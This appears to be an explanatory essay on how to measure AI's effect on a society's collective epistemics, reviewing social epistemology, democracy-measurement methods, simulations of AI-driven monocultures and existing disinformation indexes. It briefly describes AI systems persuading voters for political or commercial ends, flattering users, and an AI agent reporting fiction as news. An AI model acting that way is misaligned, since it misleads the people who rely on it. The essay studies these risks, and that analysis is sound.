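# Indicators of AI's effect on a society's collective epistemics

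## What are collective epistemics, and why try to measure AI's effect on them?

Collective epistemics is how well a society finds out, checks, shares and reasons about what is true. The term comes from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, which for most of its history focused on individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* recounts that Descartes and Locke wanted to know how one person could reach the truth with their own faculties. Social epistemology, which became an established field only in the last few decades, starts from the fact that people constantly rely on others for what they know. One branch of it, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman called "systems-oriented", studies how to design institutions that produce and spread true beliefs.

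Artificial intelligence (AI) has made collective epistemics a practical concern. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) cites a nationally representative survey in which 57% of US adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, for at least one personal purpose. If that many people now get answers, summaries and drafts from such systems, it is reasonable to ask whether societies are getting better or worse at knowing things as a result, and how anyone could tell.

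### A town and its water

Suppose the residents of a town want to know whether their tap water is safe. Few of them can find out alone, because contaminants such as lead have no taste. A technician at the water utility takes samples, and a laboratory tests them against a limit set by a regulator. A reporter writes up the results. A doctor who sees several children with the same symptoms phones the health department. Neighbours pass all of this on in a group chat and add details of their own.

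Most residents form a belief about the water, and they may well be right. Whether they are right depends on things few of them see, such as which taps the technician chose, whether the laboratory is free to publish a bad result, and whether the story reached the people in old houses with lead pipes. Collective epistemics covers the people, the institutions they rely on and the channels between them. It includes the information environment, which is the sources, channels and content through which people learn about the world.

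Counting correct beliefs would miss much of this. In each of two towns, nine in ten residents could correctly believe that their water is safe, even though one town tests it every month and the other has been lucky after ten years without testing. A survey of beliefs would give the towns the same score until the water became unsafe and only the first town found out.

Good individual reasoning does not guarantee a good collective result either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the "information cascade", in which people sensibly learn from what others do and the group still goes wrong. Suppose the first resident of the town has a misleading hint that the water is fine, and drinks it. The second has a hint that it is not, but sees the first drinking, decides the neighbour probably knows something, and drinks too. The third sees two people drinking and does the same. Most of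 the residents' own evidence pointed to a problem, but they never share it.

Philosophers who simulate networks of investigators have found that closely connected groups can do worse than loosely connected ones, because a misleading result reaches everybody at once and the group settles too early on the wrong theory. Some of them defend the "independence thesis" that rational people can form an irrational group and irrational people can form a rational one. Although these models are idealised, they are a reason to be careful about treating more sharing, or more agreement, as a sign of good collective epistemics.

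### How AI could help or harm

One of the broader inventories comes from Google DeepMind. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, argue that AI systems are turning from tools into "epistemic agents", which pursue knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and change the information environment as they do so. They list risks and opportunities for individuals and for society. Together with other recent work, their list gives five main ways in which things could get worse:

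- Falsehood becomes cheap. Columbia IGP's *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) puts the cost of producing content near zero, while checking it still takes somebody's time. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, give the case of AI-generated calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters days before the 2024 primary.
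- AI systems can persuade, and whoever controls them may use that for political or commercial ends. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) points to experiments in which conversations with AI changed voters' preferences on contested issues.
- People may let AI reason for them. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes people who accept a claim mainly because an AI system endorsed it, and *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials with the result its title states.
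- Views may become more alike. If most people consult models with overlapping training data and similar objectives, they may come to frame problems and weigh evidence in the same way, and then fewer people are placed to notice a shared mistake.
- Errors may circulate. Marchal and colleagues imagine an AI agent that picks up a fictional story about a company's collapse and reports it as news, after which other AI systems repeat the report.

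In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) expect several of these mechanisms to amplify one another. They also think AI could offer an unprecedented way to improve how people form beliefs, but that this won't happen by default.

The possible benefits often come from the same abilities. For persuasion, Marchal and colleagues cite work by Thomas Costello and others in which dialogues with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. AI agents could also check claims in political debate as they are made. They could give people easier access to expertise, for instance by explaining a doctor's jargon or suggesting what to ask a financial adviser who may have a conflict of interest. In group discussions, an AI system could raise a minority view the participants have overlooked. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* favours this kind of help but warns that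 agreement reached without human deliberation would lack the civic learning that makes it worth having.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) is more concrete. Forethought, a research group, describes five tools that near-term AI could power:

- notes that add context to misleading content anywhere on the internet
- highlighting of sentences that persuade by misleading
- track records of what public figures have claimed, predicted and promised
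- tests of AI models for bias, flattery and manipulation
- a way to trace any claim back to its evidence

Bots already write some of the context notes on the social network X, though human raters must approve them. Forethought estimates that a good AI-written note costs roughly one to ten US cents per post, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. It thinks the harder problems are social, namely whether people would adopt such tools and whether they would trust the good versions rather than the distorted ones.

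Forethought argues that most of the benefit would come from changes in what people dare to say. A society can settle into a "high-honesty equilibrium", where people notice and punish lies, so honesty is rewarded and most public information is reliable. It can also settle into a low-honesty equilibrium, where lying is unremarkable and often benefits the liar. New technology changes how difficult and risky it is to lie, and how difficult it is to check claims, so it might move a society from one equilibrium to the other. These are sketches with rough cost estimates, and Forethought says that AI could also make the situation much worse. But if the argument is right, observers should track what happens to people caught lying, as well as what readers believe.

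Another reason to look beyond individuals is that AI could improve each person's decisions while shared knowledge declines. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model in which this happens. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge (such as how shares and bonds work) and knowledge of one's own situation (such as when one will need the money). People acquire both through the same effort, which also adds a little to the general knowledge available to everyone else. AI that gives accurate personal advice makes that effort less worthwhile. People can then decide well with less work, but they contribute less to the shared knowledge that the AI also draws on.

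If people cut their effort readily enough and the advice is accurate enough, the model ends in "knowledge collapse", with no general knowledge left. Welfare therefore peaks at an intermediate level of AI accuracy, while better pooling of what humans learn always helps. If AI can also generate new knowledge in the model, some general knowledge survives the collapse, but the pattern otherwise holds as long as AI is not a perfect substitute for human effort.

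This is theory, and the evidence Acemoglu and colleagues cite for it is much narrower. They point to less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. If the theory is right, anyone who tracked only the quality of people's decisions would see improvement in the early years of a collapse.

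### Why the effect is hard to measure

All of these mechanisms are plausible, but some would improve collective epistemics while others would harm them, so the net effect can only be found by measuring it. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found that only nine of 86 publications on the harms of generative AI to the information environment claimed to measure impact. Without measurement, they argue, governments may target the wrong problem or make things worse.

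Marchal and colleagues suggest that researchers could simulate a social network of AI agents and test, for example, whether it detects and corrects an attempt to delete evidence of a historical event. They also suggest following users over long periods, or observing how a newly deployed AI agent affects real stores of knowledge.

They also name three obstacles. The loss of skills through reliance on AI may take years to show. There is no agreed way to quantify collective epistemic health. And the technology changes so fast that the findings of a long study may not apply to the systems people are using by the time it ends. The first and third obstacles conflict, because detecting slow effects requires the long studies that fast change makes less useful. The second is partly a problem of values. Marchal and colleagues note that societies have no single set of epistemic goals, since some people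 put free speech above everything while others would restrict harmful speech.

### Indicators, and what they can show

An indicator is one observable quantity used as a sign of something nobody can observe directly. In the town, monthly sales of bottled water could be an indicator of distrust in the tap water. An index is a score that combines several indicators, such as bottled-water sales, complaints to the utility, and the share of residents who say in a survey that they doubt the test results.

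Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements of the same thing agree. Two clerks who add up the same till receipts will get the same total, so the figure for bottled water sales is highly reliable. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. The sales figure is a poor measure of distrust in the town's water, because people also buy more bottled water in a heatwave. Even with a perfect measure of distrust, we would learn little about the town's collective epistemics without testing the water, because distrust is a good sign if the water is bad.

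A valid indicator can also stop being valid. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues discuss public comments on planned agency rules. Officials often treat a coherent, well-argued comment as a rough sign that the writer knows and cares about the subject. Once AI drafts such comments for everyone, two officials may still agree on how well argued each one is, but that quality no longer shows how much the public knows or cares.

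People who argue about AI and society often conflate three questions that need different evidence. Suppose a survey finds that 60% of the town's residents know whether the water met the legal limit last year.

Judging whether 60% is low requires a standard, or results from other towns that asked the same question in the same way. To tell whether things are getting worse, we need an earlier survey. If the figure was 70% the year before, knowledge has probably fallen, even if the survey always overstates it by ten points. A constant error cancels out when one year's figure is subtracted from the other's, so a survey can measure the trend well even if it measures the level poorly.

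Whether AI caused the decline is a separate question. Suppose chatbot use in the town rose that year and the local newspaper closed. Attributing the decline to chatbots requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without them, and two survey figures don't provide one. A counterfactual is also needed when the figure rises or stays the same. Had it stayed at 70%, chatbots might have had no effect, or they might have explained the test results to enough people to offset the newspaper's closure.

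### Democracy measurement as a precedent

Political scientists have faced these questions for decades in measuring democracy, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. Three projects are the best known. Polity codes how states organise political authority, and its current version covers 167 countries from 1800 to 2018, according to the Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project*. Freedom House, an American non-profit organisation, has rated countries' political rights and civil liberties since the 1970s. Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, is the largest. According to its *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), it draws on over 4,200 scholars and other country experts and covers more than 600 attributes of democracy from 1789 to 2025. Typically, five or more experts rate each indicator, and V-Dem publishes five indices for different definitions of democracy. Researchers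 on these projects have had to break a disputed idea into parts that someone can score, reconcile experts who disagree and defend their trend lines against critics. Anyone who wants a yearly measure of collective epistemics will have to do the same. They will also need continued funding, the lack of which has led the Center for Systemic Peace to hold back updates to Polity.

The analogy is weaker in two places, and the first is the speed of change. A constitution or an electoral law often stays unchanged for years, so it makes sense for V-Dem's experts to score a country as it stood on 31 December. AI systems change much faster. Parikh and colleagues, writing about health research, point out that model updates alter what people are exposed to between one observation and the next, and that the most rigorous studies concern models that newer ones have already surpassed. Two yearly scores could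 easily describe the effects of quite different technologies.

Much AI use is also private. Elections and court rulings leave public traces that a country expert can assess, whereas a conversation with a chatbot about a vaccine is normally visible only to the user and the company. Company logs would be of limited help because they cover only active users. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on them to studying the effects of smoking with data on cigarette buyers alone. People who never open a chatbot still encounter AI in their news feeds and search results.

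## How can a concept be measured when people disagree about what it means?

Measuring collective epistemics year by year requires defining it first, and people want different things from it. Some want citizens to hold true beliefs, while others care more about whether citizens argue openly and give reasons. Two such people could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether a year had been good for collective epistemics.

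### Essentially contested concepts

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) argued that the proper use of certain concepts "inevitably involves endless disputes". His main example is an invented sport that resembles skittles. It has no points, judges or season, and "the champions" are the team that plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction and another for spin. Every team needs some of all three, but supporters weigh them differently. They all call their own team the champions and try to convert everyone else.

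Gallie sets seven conditions for such a concept. It must express approval of some achievement. The achievement must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently by importance, and the standard for it must be able to change with circumstances. Each side must also know that others dispute its use of the term. A confusion in which people use one word for two things, and would stop arguing if they noticed, could also meet these five conditions. Gallie therefore adds two more. All sides must trace their versions back to a common exemplar, as if rival teams had all learned by imitating the same great team, and their rivalry must plausibly help to develop what the exemplar achieved.

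Democracy is one of Gallie's cases. It can mean mainly that a majority can choose and remove governments, that citizens of every background can reach positions of leadership, or that citizens take an active part in politics at all levels. The exemplar is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. Gallie was less sure that rivalry over the meaning was beneficial in this case, since fights over the word might just inflame existing conflicts.

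Collective epistemics fits most of the conditions. The term expresses approval, it covers many parts that people rank differently, and AI keeps changing what a society could reasonably hope to achieve. The common exemplar is harder to find. Some people might point to the early scientific societies and others to a free press or the jury trial, and it isn't obvious that these belong to one tradition. The term may therefore cover several things that people have not yet separated. Whether it names one concept or several, it can be measured in much the same way, by defining the versions separately and scoring each one.

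Critics of Gallie have worried about relativism, since any use of a concept might seem as good as another if none is correct. The history of research on democracy is more encouraging, because successive definitions gave many researchers a shared meaning stable enough for collecting comparable data, even though they didn't settle what democracy really is. In the 1940s the economist Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy as a competition for the people's vote. The political scientist Robert Dahl later developed a fuller list of the institutions it requires. Others then added that elected governments must actually have the power to govern, because the military had kept some of that power in some Latin American countries.

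### Four levels between an idea and a score

Political scientists distinguish four levels in any measurement of this kind. In the case of the town and its water, they might look like this:

1. The background concept is everything people mean by a term. For collective epistemics it includes true beliefs, honest officials, open argument and much else.
2. The systematised concept is the definition that particular researchers adopt, such as "the share of residents whose beliefs about the water match the latest tests".
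3. The indicators are ways of scoring cases, such as a survey that asks 1,000 residents whether the water met the legal limit.
4. The scores are the results, such as 60% for one town in one year.

Researchers also work back up the list, using what they learn from the scores to revise the definition. Suppose a town scores 95%, and researchers then learn that the utility falsified its tests. The residents' beliefs matched the test results but not the actual water quality. The researchers would probably amend their definition, much as scholars of Latin America did when they added the power to govern to their definition of democracy.

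The levels also help to separate complaints about validity from complaints about the definition. A researcher might give Mexico 5 out of 10 for democracy in a year before 2000, when the long-dominant party lost the presidency. One critic might say that the indicator overlooks pressure on voters, although the researcher's own definition requires free elections. Another might say that democracy should include economic equality. Only the first complaint concerns validity, because it is about whether the scores capture the researcher's definition. The second is about which definition to adopt, so better data would not settle it.

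Content validation, one of three kinds of evidence about validity, compares the indicator with the definition and looks for anything missing or extraneous. Several well-known studies defined democracy as including universal suffrage but scored countries by whether men could vote, which left out women's suffrage. Critics objected to another democracy score because it included something extraneous. It used the vote share of all parties except the largest, which partly measured the country's party system.

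Convergent and discriminant validation checks whether indicators of the same concept agree with one another and differ from indicators of other concepts. Voter turnout, for example, correlates only weakly with other proposed measures of democracy, which suggests that it measures participation rather than democracy. However, if a new indicator is supposed to capture something that older ones miss, a near-perfect correlation with them suggests that it does not.

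Nomological validation, also called construct validation, tests whether scores behave as well-established theories predict. If researchers were confident that people know less about their council after the local newspaper closes, scores on a valid measure of local knowledge should fall after closures. This check will be hard to use for collective epistemics, where few causal relationships are that well established. It can also lead to circular reasoning, since a team that believed AI to be harmful might discard every indicator that did not worsen as AI use grew, then cite the remaining indicators as evidence of harm.

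Problems can start earlier, with the list of components. *Conceptualizing and Measuring Democracy* (Munck and Verkuilen, 2002) reviewed the leading democracy indexes of the time and urged researchers to begin with the concept, divide it into attributes, and only then look for variables. It warned about two faults in particular, redundancy and conflation. Redundancy means several variables measure the same attribute, which gives that attribute more weight than intended. An epistemic index that included the number of fact-checking organisations, their staff and their output would count fact-checking three times. Conflation means a variable is placed under an attribute to which it doesn't belong. For example, internet speed measures access, so it doesn't belong under an attribute for how well citizens reason.

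### Separate scores, with the causes left out

V-Dem handles the dispute over what democracy means by publishing several indexes based on different principles. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring et al., 2026) starts from the view that nobody agrees on what democracy means beyond a vague notion of rule by the people. It identifies seven principles in the literature: electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative, egalitarian, majoritarian and consensual. V-Dem's five published indexes cover the first five. Its researchers could not find a defensible way to measure the majoritarian and consensual principles in full, so they offer narrower measures of some core aspects.

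They acknowledge that the principles can conflict. Protecting individual liberties can limit what a majority may do, and people who favour majority rule want different institutions from people who favour consensus. Separate scores let researchers study such trade-offs in the data. The Loop's *How to measure democracy* explains that International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, goes further by scoring five attributes of democracy and giving no overall score or ranking.

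V-Dem's five indexes overlap. Coppedge and colleagues would not call any country without elections democratic, so they build the electoral index into the other four. If a country's elections deteriorate, it loses points on all five, even if its courts and public debates are as good as before. V-Dem also publishes component indexes without the electoral part, for anyone who wants to study one principle alone. A project to measure collective epistemics would likewise have to choose whether to build one principle into every index. Accuracy is the obvious candidate, since few people would praise a society whose members were wrong about most things that matter, however polite and open they were. But if accuracy entered every score, the scores would tend to rise and fall together and would hide some of the disagreement they were meant to show.

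V-Dem also keeps the causes of democracy out of its definition. Coppedge and colleagues do not count economic development, colonial history or political culture as part of democracy, though all three may affect whether a country becomes democratic. Munck and Verkuilen had criticised Freedom House for including several items about the market economy in its ratings, which made them a poor tool for finding out whether markets and democracy go together. *Chasing the Wind*, a study of Philippine democracy, quotes similar advice from the sociologist Kenneth Bollen: "Distinct concepts should be treated distinctly." Bollen criticised an index that mixed democracy with political stability, because nobody could tell which of the two was responsible for a result.

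The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. Suppose researchers who regard dependence on chatbots as unhealthy create an epistemic index. They average the percentage of people who answer a set of factual questions correctly and the percentage who do not use chatbots. In the first year, 60% answer correctly and 20% use chatbots, so the index is the average of 60 and 80, which is 70. Two years later, 60% still answer correctly but chatbot use has risen to 60%, so the index falls to the average of 60 and 40, which is 50.

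The index has dropped by 20 points although nobody knows any less. A researcher who compared it with AI use would find a strong negative relationship, but only because the formula counts chatbot use as a harm. If its designers had considered chatbot use a benefit, the index would have risen from 40 to 60 on the same facts. Researchers couldn't use either version to test whether AI changes what people know.

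AI use should therefore be tracked in its own series, as a measure of exposure. The same applies to components that include AI less visibly. For example, the share of articles written by AI belongs with exposure, but the share of articles containing a false claim can be a component if it counts human and AI falsehoods the same way. A useful test is whether the component could get better or worse in a world without AI.

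Some people will object that thinking for oneself is part of what makes a society epistemically healthy, so handing the work to a machine is a loss whatever the results. An index could legitimately include this conception, but it should then measure people's ability to reason without help, which researchers can test directly. They could then study whether chatbot use reduces that ability, instead of counting chatbot use as a loss by definition.

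### Five conceptions of good collective epistemics

At least five conceptions have serious defenders, and each would lead to different measurements.

The simplest definition is true belief. Alvin Goldman judged social practices by how well they lead people to the truth. An obvious indicator is the share of adults who correctly answer questions with settled answers. But somebody has to decide which questions matter, and a high score may be due to luck, as in the town that went years without testing its water.

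Theorists of deliberative democracy put more weight on public justification, meaning that people who make or support a decision owe others reasons they can examine. V-Dem's similar deliberative principle calls for "respectful and reason-based dialogue at all levels" in place of appeals to emotion or narrow interests. One possible indicator is the share of major government decisions for which officials publish their reasons and reply to the main objections. A country could score well on this indicator even if its officials and citizens were mistaken about many things.

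A third conception is well-placed trust, which means trusting reliable sources and distrusting unreliable ones. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that societies should not simply aim for more trust, because trust in the untrustworthy does harm. The indicator would therefore be how much more people trust reliable sources than unreliable ones, which is harder to survey than trust itself.

Variety of inquiry matters for a different reason. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, who worked on the network simulations mentioned earlier, concluded that a community can do better if some members keep pursuing an unpopular theory for a while. An indicator of this variety would measure how much investigators differ in their methods or hypotheses, regardless of whether they are right.

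Elizabeth Seger and colleagues focus on epistemic security, a society's ability to keep producing and sharing reliable information under attack or strain. A society may look healthy by every other measure until the first serious attack, so a drill could provide an indicator, such as how many hours hospital and newsroom staff take to identify a forged emergency notice.

### Where the conceptions conflict

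The choice between the five matters because they may not rise and fall together. The independence thesis from the previous section, which Zollman defended with Conor Mayo-Wilson and David Danks, gives one reason to expect conflict. If rational people can form an irrational group, measures of how well individuals reason cannot replace measures of how well the group reasons.

A recent simulation shows how AI could produce such a gap. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) models a community of 100 researchers or research teams, each with a strategy of 20 yes-or-no decisions. In drug discovery, these might include whether to use a particular prediction program or test on a particular animal. The value of each decision depends on several others (nine in the main results), so a team can get stuck with a strategy that no single change would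 improve, even though a very different strategy would be better.

In each round, a team copies its most successful neighbour, changes one decision within its own expertise, or asks an AI system. The AI covers only the ten "computational" decisions. It recommends whatever the best-performing team in the community is currently doing on those ten, regardless of the asking team's other ten decisions. Teams adopt a change only if it improves their results. Fazelpour and colleagues varied how often teams asked the AI and ran each version of the model 1,000 times.

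To measure diversity, they count the decisions on which each pair of teams differs, average this over all pairs in each round, and add up the averages over the whole run. They include every round because almost every community eventually settles on a single strategy, with or without AI. Someone who measured diversity only at the end would find almost none in either case and conclude that AI had made no difference.

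AI advice of this kind reduced diversity in every setting, by 25% on average. Its effect on results depended mainly on whether the computational decisions could be made separately from the rest. Fazelpour and colleagues measure this separation as the share of dependencies that stay within the computational half of the decisions or within the other half. When the share was 0.8 or more, low to moderate use of the AI led to better final results than no AI. At 0.7 or below, it brought negligible benefits at best, and heavy use did harm.

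The AI brought substantial gains early on, as good practices spread quickly. A small benefit lasted when each team had expertise in only five of the 20 decisions. When teams could handle 15 decisions themselves, the community often ended up worse off than it would have been without the AI. Although each team had accepted only improvements, the community had settled too soon on a strategy that was merely decent.

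In some runs that ended badly, an indicator of success would have risen in the early rounds while the diversity measure would have shown a loss. But lower diversity wasn't a reliable warning. It also fell sharply in the settings where the AI helped most, because teams were agreeing on something better. A yearly report would need to track both success and diversity, with some indication of whether the problems in question can be split up.

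The result also depends on the AI's design. When the simulated AI tailored its advice to each team's other decisions, it improved results in a much wider range of conditions, and at low rates of use it preserved or slightly increased diversity. However, this version had perfect information about each team's situation, which no real system has. Teams in the model also see at once whether advice helps, while real researchers may discover a bad recommendation only years later. Fazelpour and colleagues expect poorly fitting advice to do far more harm in practice than in the model.

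### One chatbot under five conceptions

The town's elected water board is a smaller example, simple enough to work out by hand. Its eleven members decide yes-or-no questions of fact by majority vote. Without help, each member is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Then all eleven start to adopt the answers of the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time.

Each member is now right more often, but the board is right less often. When the eleven members voted independently, the majority was right about 92% of the time, because other members' correct votes usually outweighed one member's mistake. Now all eleven are right or wrong together, so the board is right 80% of the time.

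| Conception | What to measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (individuals) | How often the average member is right | 70% | 80% | Better |
| True belief (group) | How often the majority is right | 92% | 80% | Worse |
| Public justification | Share of decisions with published reasons and replies to objections | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on how members use the chatbot |
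| Well-placed trust | How much more often members accept the chatbot's right answers than its wrong ones | No chatbot | No difference | Mixed |
| Variety of inquiry | How often two members disagree | 42% | 0% | Worse |
| Security | What an attacker must corrupt to reverse a correct vote of eight to three | Three members | One chatbot | Probably worse |

True belief has two rows because Goldman's standard doesn't by itself determine whose beliefs to count. A survey of the individual members would show progress, even though the town got worse decisions about its water.

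The accuracy figures don't measure public justification. If members ask the chatbot for evidence and publish it with their votes, the board may explain its decisions better than before. If they only report the chatbot's answer, the board will explain them worse, and since no dissenters are left, probably no member will object.

The assessment of trust is mixed, for a reason related to the independence thesis. A member who is right 70% of the time benefits from following a source that is right 80% of the time. But members accept the source's false answers as readily as its true ones, so their trust does not track how reliable the source is on each question.

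The security row is based on the assumption that a chatbot is no harder to corrupt than three people. A well-defended chatbot might be harder to corrupt, but an attacker who succeeded could mislead every other board that relied on it.

How much the town loses depends on how many board members use the chatbot. If only three do, the average member is right 73% of the time and the board 90% of the time, so the damage is slight. Once six follow it, they form a majority, and the other five cannot change any result.

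The example also exaggerates how independent people were beforehand. Members who read the same newspaper already shared some of its errors. In the extreme case, if all eleven had always made the same mistakes, the board would have been right 70% of the time, and the chatbot would have improved the board's decisions as well as its members' beliefs. Researchers would need to know how alike a society's errors were before AI to tell whether AI is making them more alike in a harmful way.

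People can sometimes agree on whether a change is good or bad without agreeing on what the concept means. If the chatbot had been right only 60% of the time, individual accuracy would have fallen as well, and people who prioritize true belief, variety or security would all have had reason to call the change a loss. Disputes about the concept matter most when some scores rise and others fall, and a single average would hide those cases.

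## What do existing indexes of information environments measure?

Scholars, think tanks, advocacy groups and technology companies already publish indexes that score countries' information environments, and a yearly measure of AI's effect could build on these. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Zurich, has a Scientific Panel on Indexing the Information Environment that aims to evaluate the existing indexes and then propose a framework for what makes an information environment healthy. *Resilience and vulnerability to misinformation and disinformation in political information environments* (Esser, Solis, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compares ten of the indexes.

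### Vulnerability, resilience and proxies

All ten indexes concern political misinformation and disinformation. Disinformation is falsehood spread deliberately, while people who spread misinformation may believe it. Esser and colleagues organise their comparison around vulnerability (the conditions that help falsehoods spread) and resilience (the conditions that contain them). *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* (Peißker, Cowburn and Klinger, 2025) treats resilience as an ability of whole societies as well as individuals. The town with the water problem can have both a vulnerability, such as old lead pipes, and a source of resilience, such as an independent laboratory.

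According to Esser and colleagues, most indexes of information environments rely on structural, perceptual or behavioural proxies instead of direct measures. A structural proxy might be a press-freedom rating, a perceptual one a survey of trust in the news, and a behavioural one data on which articles people share.

Esser and colleagues conclude that readers should treat the scores as "comparative diagnostics", not as estimates of how much disinformation a country has. A country ranked 30th may have less false news than one ranked 10th if nobody has much reason to target it. They also advise caution about rankings and suggest using several indexes together, because the ten differ in their theories, methods and the parts of the information environment they emphasise.

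The Carnegie Endowment's *Assessing National Information Ecosystems* (2025) argues that researchers have yet to find measures of the information environment equivalent to the temperature and water-level readings that climate scientists can take repeatedly. Such measures would have to be feasible, repeatable, quantifiable and comparable across cultures. Most existing indexes were built to compare countries. Tracking AI's effect requires comparing years, and an index that compares countries well can be nearly useless for that.

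### Asking people how lost they feel

The Epistemic Vulnerability index, which appeared in 2024, is among the closest in aim to a measure of collective epistemics. Its designer argues that counting falsehoods misses part of the problem, because people can lose their bearings even when much of what they read is true. The index therefore combines three things that people report in surveys:

- perceived exposure to disinformation, or how often they think they come across it
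- distrust of the professional news media
- disorientation, the feeling that they cannot tell fact from falsehood

Someone who sees many falsehoods and distrusts newspapers may still feel sure they know what is going on, either with good reason or out of overconfidence.

A country's score is the sum of its average answers on the three components, with the trust scale reversed so that high numbers mean distrust. The data cover 36,775 people in 20 Western democracies and come from a 2018 European survey and two later American ones. Scores near zero are about average for the group. Hungary is the most vulnerable at 3.92, the United States is fourth at 2.47, and Denmark is the second least vulnerable at −4.72. Scores are generally low in Northern Europe and high in Spain and Eastern Europe.

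Vulnerability was higher in countries with more ideological polarisation, stronger populist parties and a press more closely aligned with political parties, and lower in countries with more parties. Hostility between supporters of different parties made no clear difference after controlling for the other factors. Countries where more people watch public television every day also seemed less vulnerable, but that result was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.069 and 0.094).

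The statistical models account for about three-quarters of the differences between countries, but a model with six or seven explanatory variables can fit 20 countries closely by chance. Because the data come from a single point in time, they can't show which way the causation runs or whether the index is stable from one year to the next.

The index does pass two of the standard checks. Its Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when components rise and fall together, is 0.81, which researchers usually regard as good. But a population that is gloomy about public life in general might give gloomy answers to all three survey questions, which would produce a high alpha without showing that the answers reflect anything about the news. The index's country ranking also has a correlation of 0.92 with the one in *Resilience to Online Disinformation* (2020), where Humprecht, Esser and Van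 Aelst sorted 18 Western democracies by structural features of their politics and media. Those features include trust in the news, however, so some of that agreement is built in.

The more serious problem is that all three components are self-reports. Suppose a government campaign warns people about AI-generated videos. Afterwards, the share of adults who say they see false news at least once a week rises from 40% to 55%. Adults also trust the news a little less and feel less able to judge what is real. The country's score gets worse on every component, although people are reading and watching the same things as before.

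Emma Hoes and colleagues found something similar in experiments, where prominent interventions against misinformation reduced false beliefs but also made people more sceptical, including of accurate information. The index would arguably be right to count the added scepticism as a harm, but it would miss the reduction in false beliefs, and it couldn't distinguish a worse information environment from a more nervous public.

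The opposite error may matter more as AI improves, because people can only report the disinformation they notice. If convincing fakes replaced crude ones, perceived exposure would fall, people might feel less disoriented, and the score would improve even as more of them were deceived.

Measuring distrust raises the difficulty that O'Neill pointed out, because well-placed distrust does no harm. Hungary scores worst on this index and also scores poorly on press freedom, so some of its citizens' distrust may be warranted. If so, the index counts good judgement as vulnerability.

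### Building a score from predictors

Open Society Institute – Sofia's *The Media Literacy Index 2026* (2026) avoids these problems by not asking people about disinformation. The institute, a Bulgarian policy organisation, has published the index since 2017, and it now covers 41 European countries. Despite its name, the index measures what the institute calls predictors of media literacy, which are conditions that should make a society harder to mislead, such as good schools and a free press.

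Press freedom makes up 40% of a country's score in the Media Literacy Index, split equally between ratings from Freedom House and Reporters Without Borders. Education makes up 45%. Most of that comes from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). PISA reading results alone make up 30% of the overall score. Trust in other people accounts for 10%, and a United Nations measure of online political participation accounts for the remaining 5%.

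The index converts each input to a scale from 0 to 100 that shows where a country stands relative to the others. Denmark gets 73 on each of the two press-freedom ratings, which together contribute 29.2 points to its total. Education contributes 28.0, trust 9.5 and online participation 3.9. The sum is 70.6, which rounds to 71 and puts Denmark in first place, just ahead of Finland, Ireland and the Netherlands. Kosovo comes last with 16.

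The index seems a reasonable guide to which countries are likely to cope with disinformation. The institute reports that people in high-scoring countries are less likely to avoid the news. For example, 63% of people in Bulgaria, which scores 32, say they sometimes or often avoid it, compared with about 30% or fewer in the Nordic countries and the Netherlands. This is weak evidence that the index is valid, because richer countries with better government would probably do well on both measures even if their citizens were no harder to fool. Denmark also tops a pilot index described in *AI amplified democratic backsliding* (2026). Such agreement on which countries are in good shape is little help in judging whether any of them is getting better or worse.

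The institute names generative AI as one of the main challenges in the 2026 edition, but none of the index's inputs concerns AI, and most of them could not quickly reflect its effects. The edition uses the latest data available in June 2025. The PISA data come from tests that pupils in most countries took in 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November. Freedom House stopped publishing its *Freedom of the Press* ratings after 2017, so that part of the score appears to be even older. Together these two inputs make up 60% of the 2026 score.

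Even with fresh data, the index might barely change if AI seriously harmed teenagers' reading. If that harm lowered one country's PISA result by ten points, roughly half a year of schooling, while other countries' results stayed the same, the country's index score would drop by 1 to 1.5 points, going by the published figures. A drop that small would be hard to notice among the other changes in scores. Between the 2023 and 2026 editions, 27 of the 41 countries moved by two points or less, but Cyprus lost six, the Netherlands gained seven and Montenegro gained twelve.

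The scores only show how countries compare with one another, so they wouldn't change if reading fell by ten points in every country. The average of the 41 scores was 49.0 in 2023 and 48.9 in 2026, and it would probably have been about the same whatever had happened in between. This is a serious weakness for studying AI, because the same few systems are arriving in all of these countries at roughly the same time, and an index of this kind can't show a decline that the countries share.

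The index could still be useful in a study that took its outcome data from another source. If researchers had a good yearly measure of what people know, they could test whether AI does more damage in countries that started with weaker schools and a less free press. Inputs that predate ChatGPT are an advantage here, because AI can't have affected them.

### Asking about AI every two months

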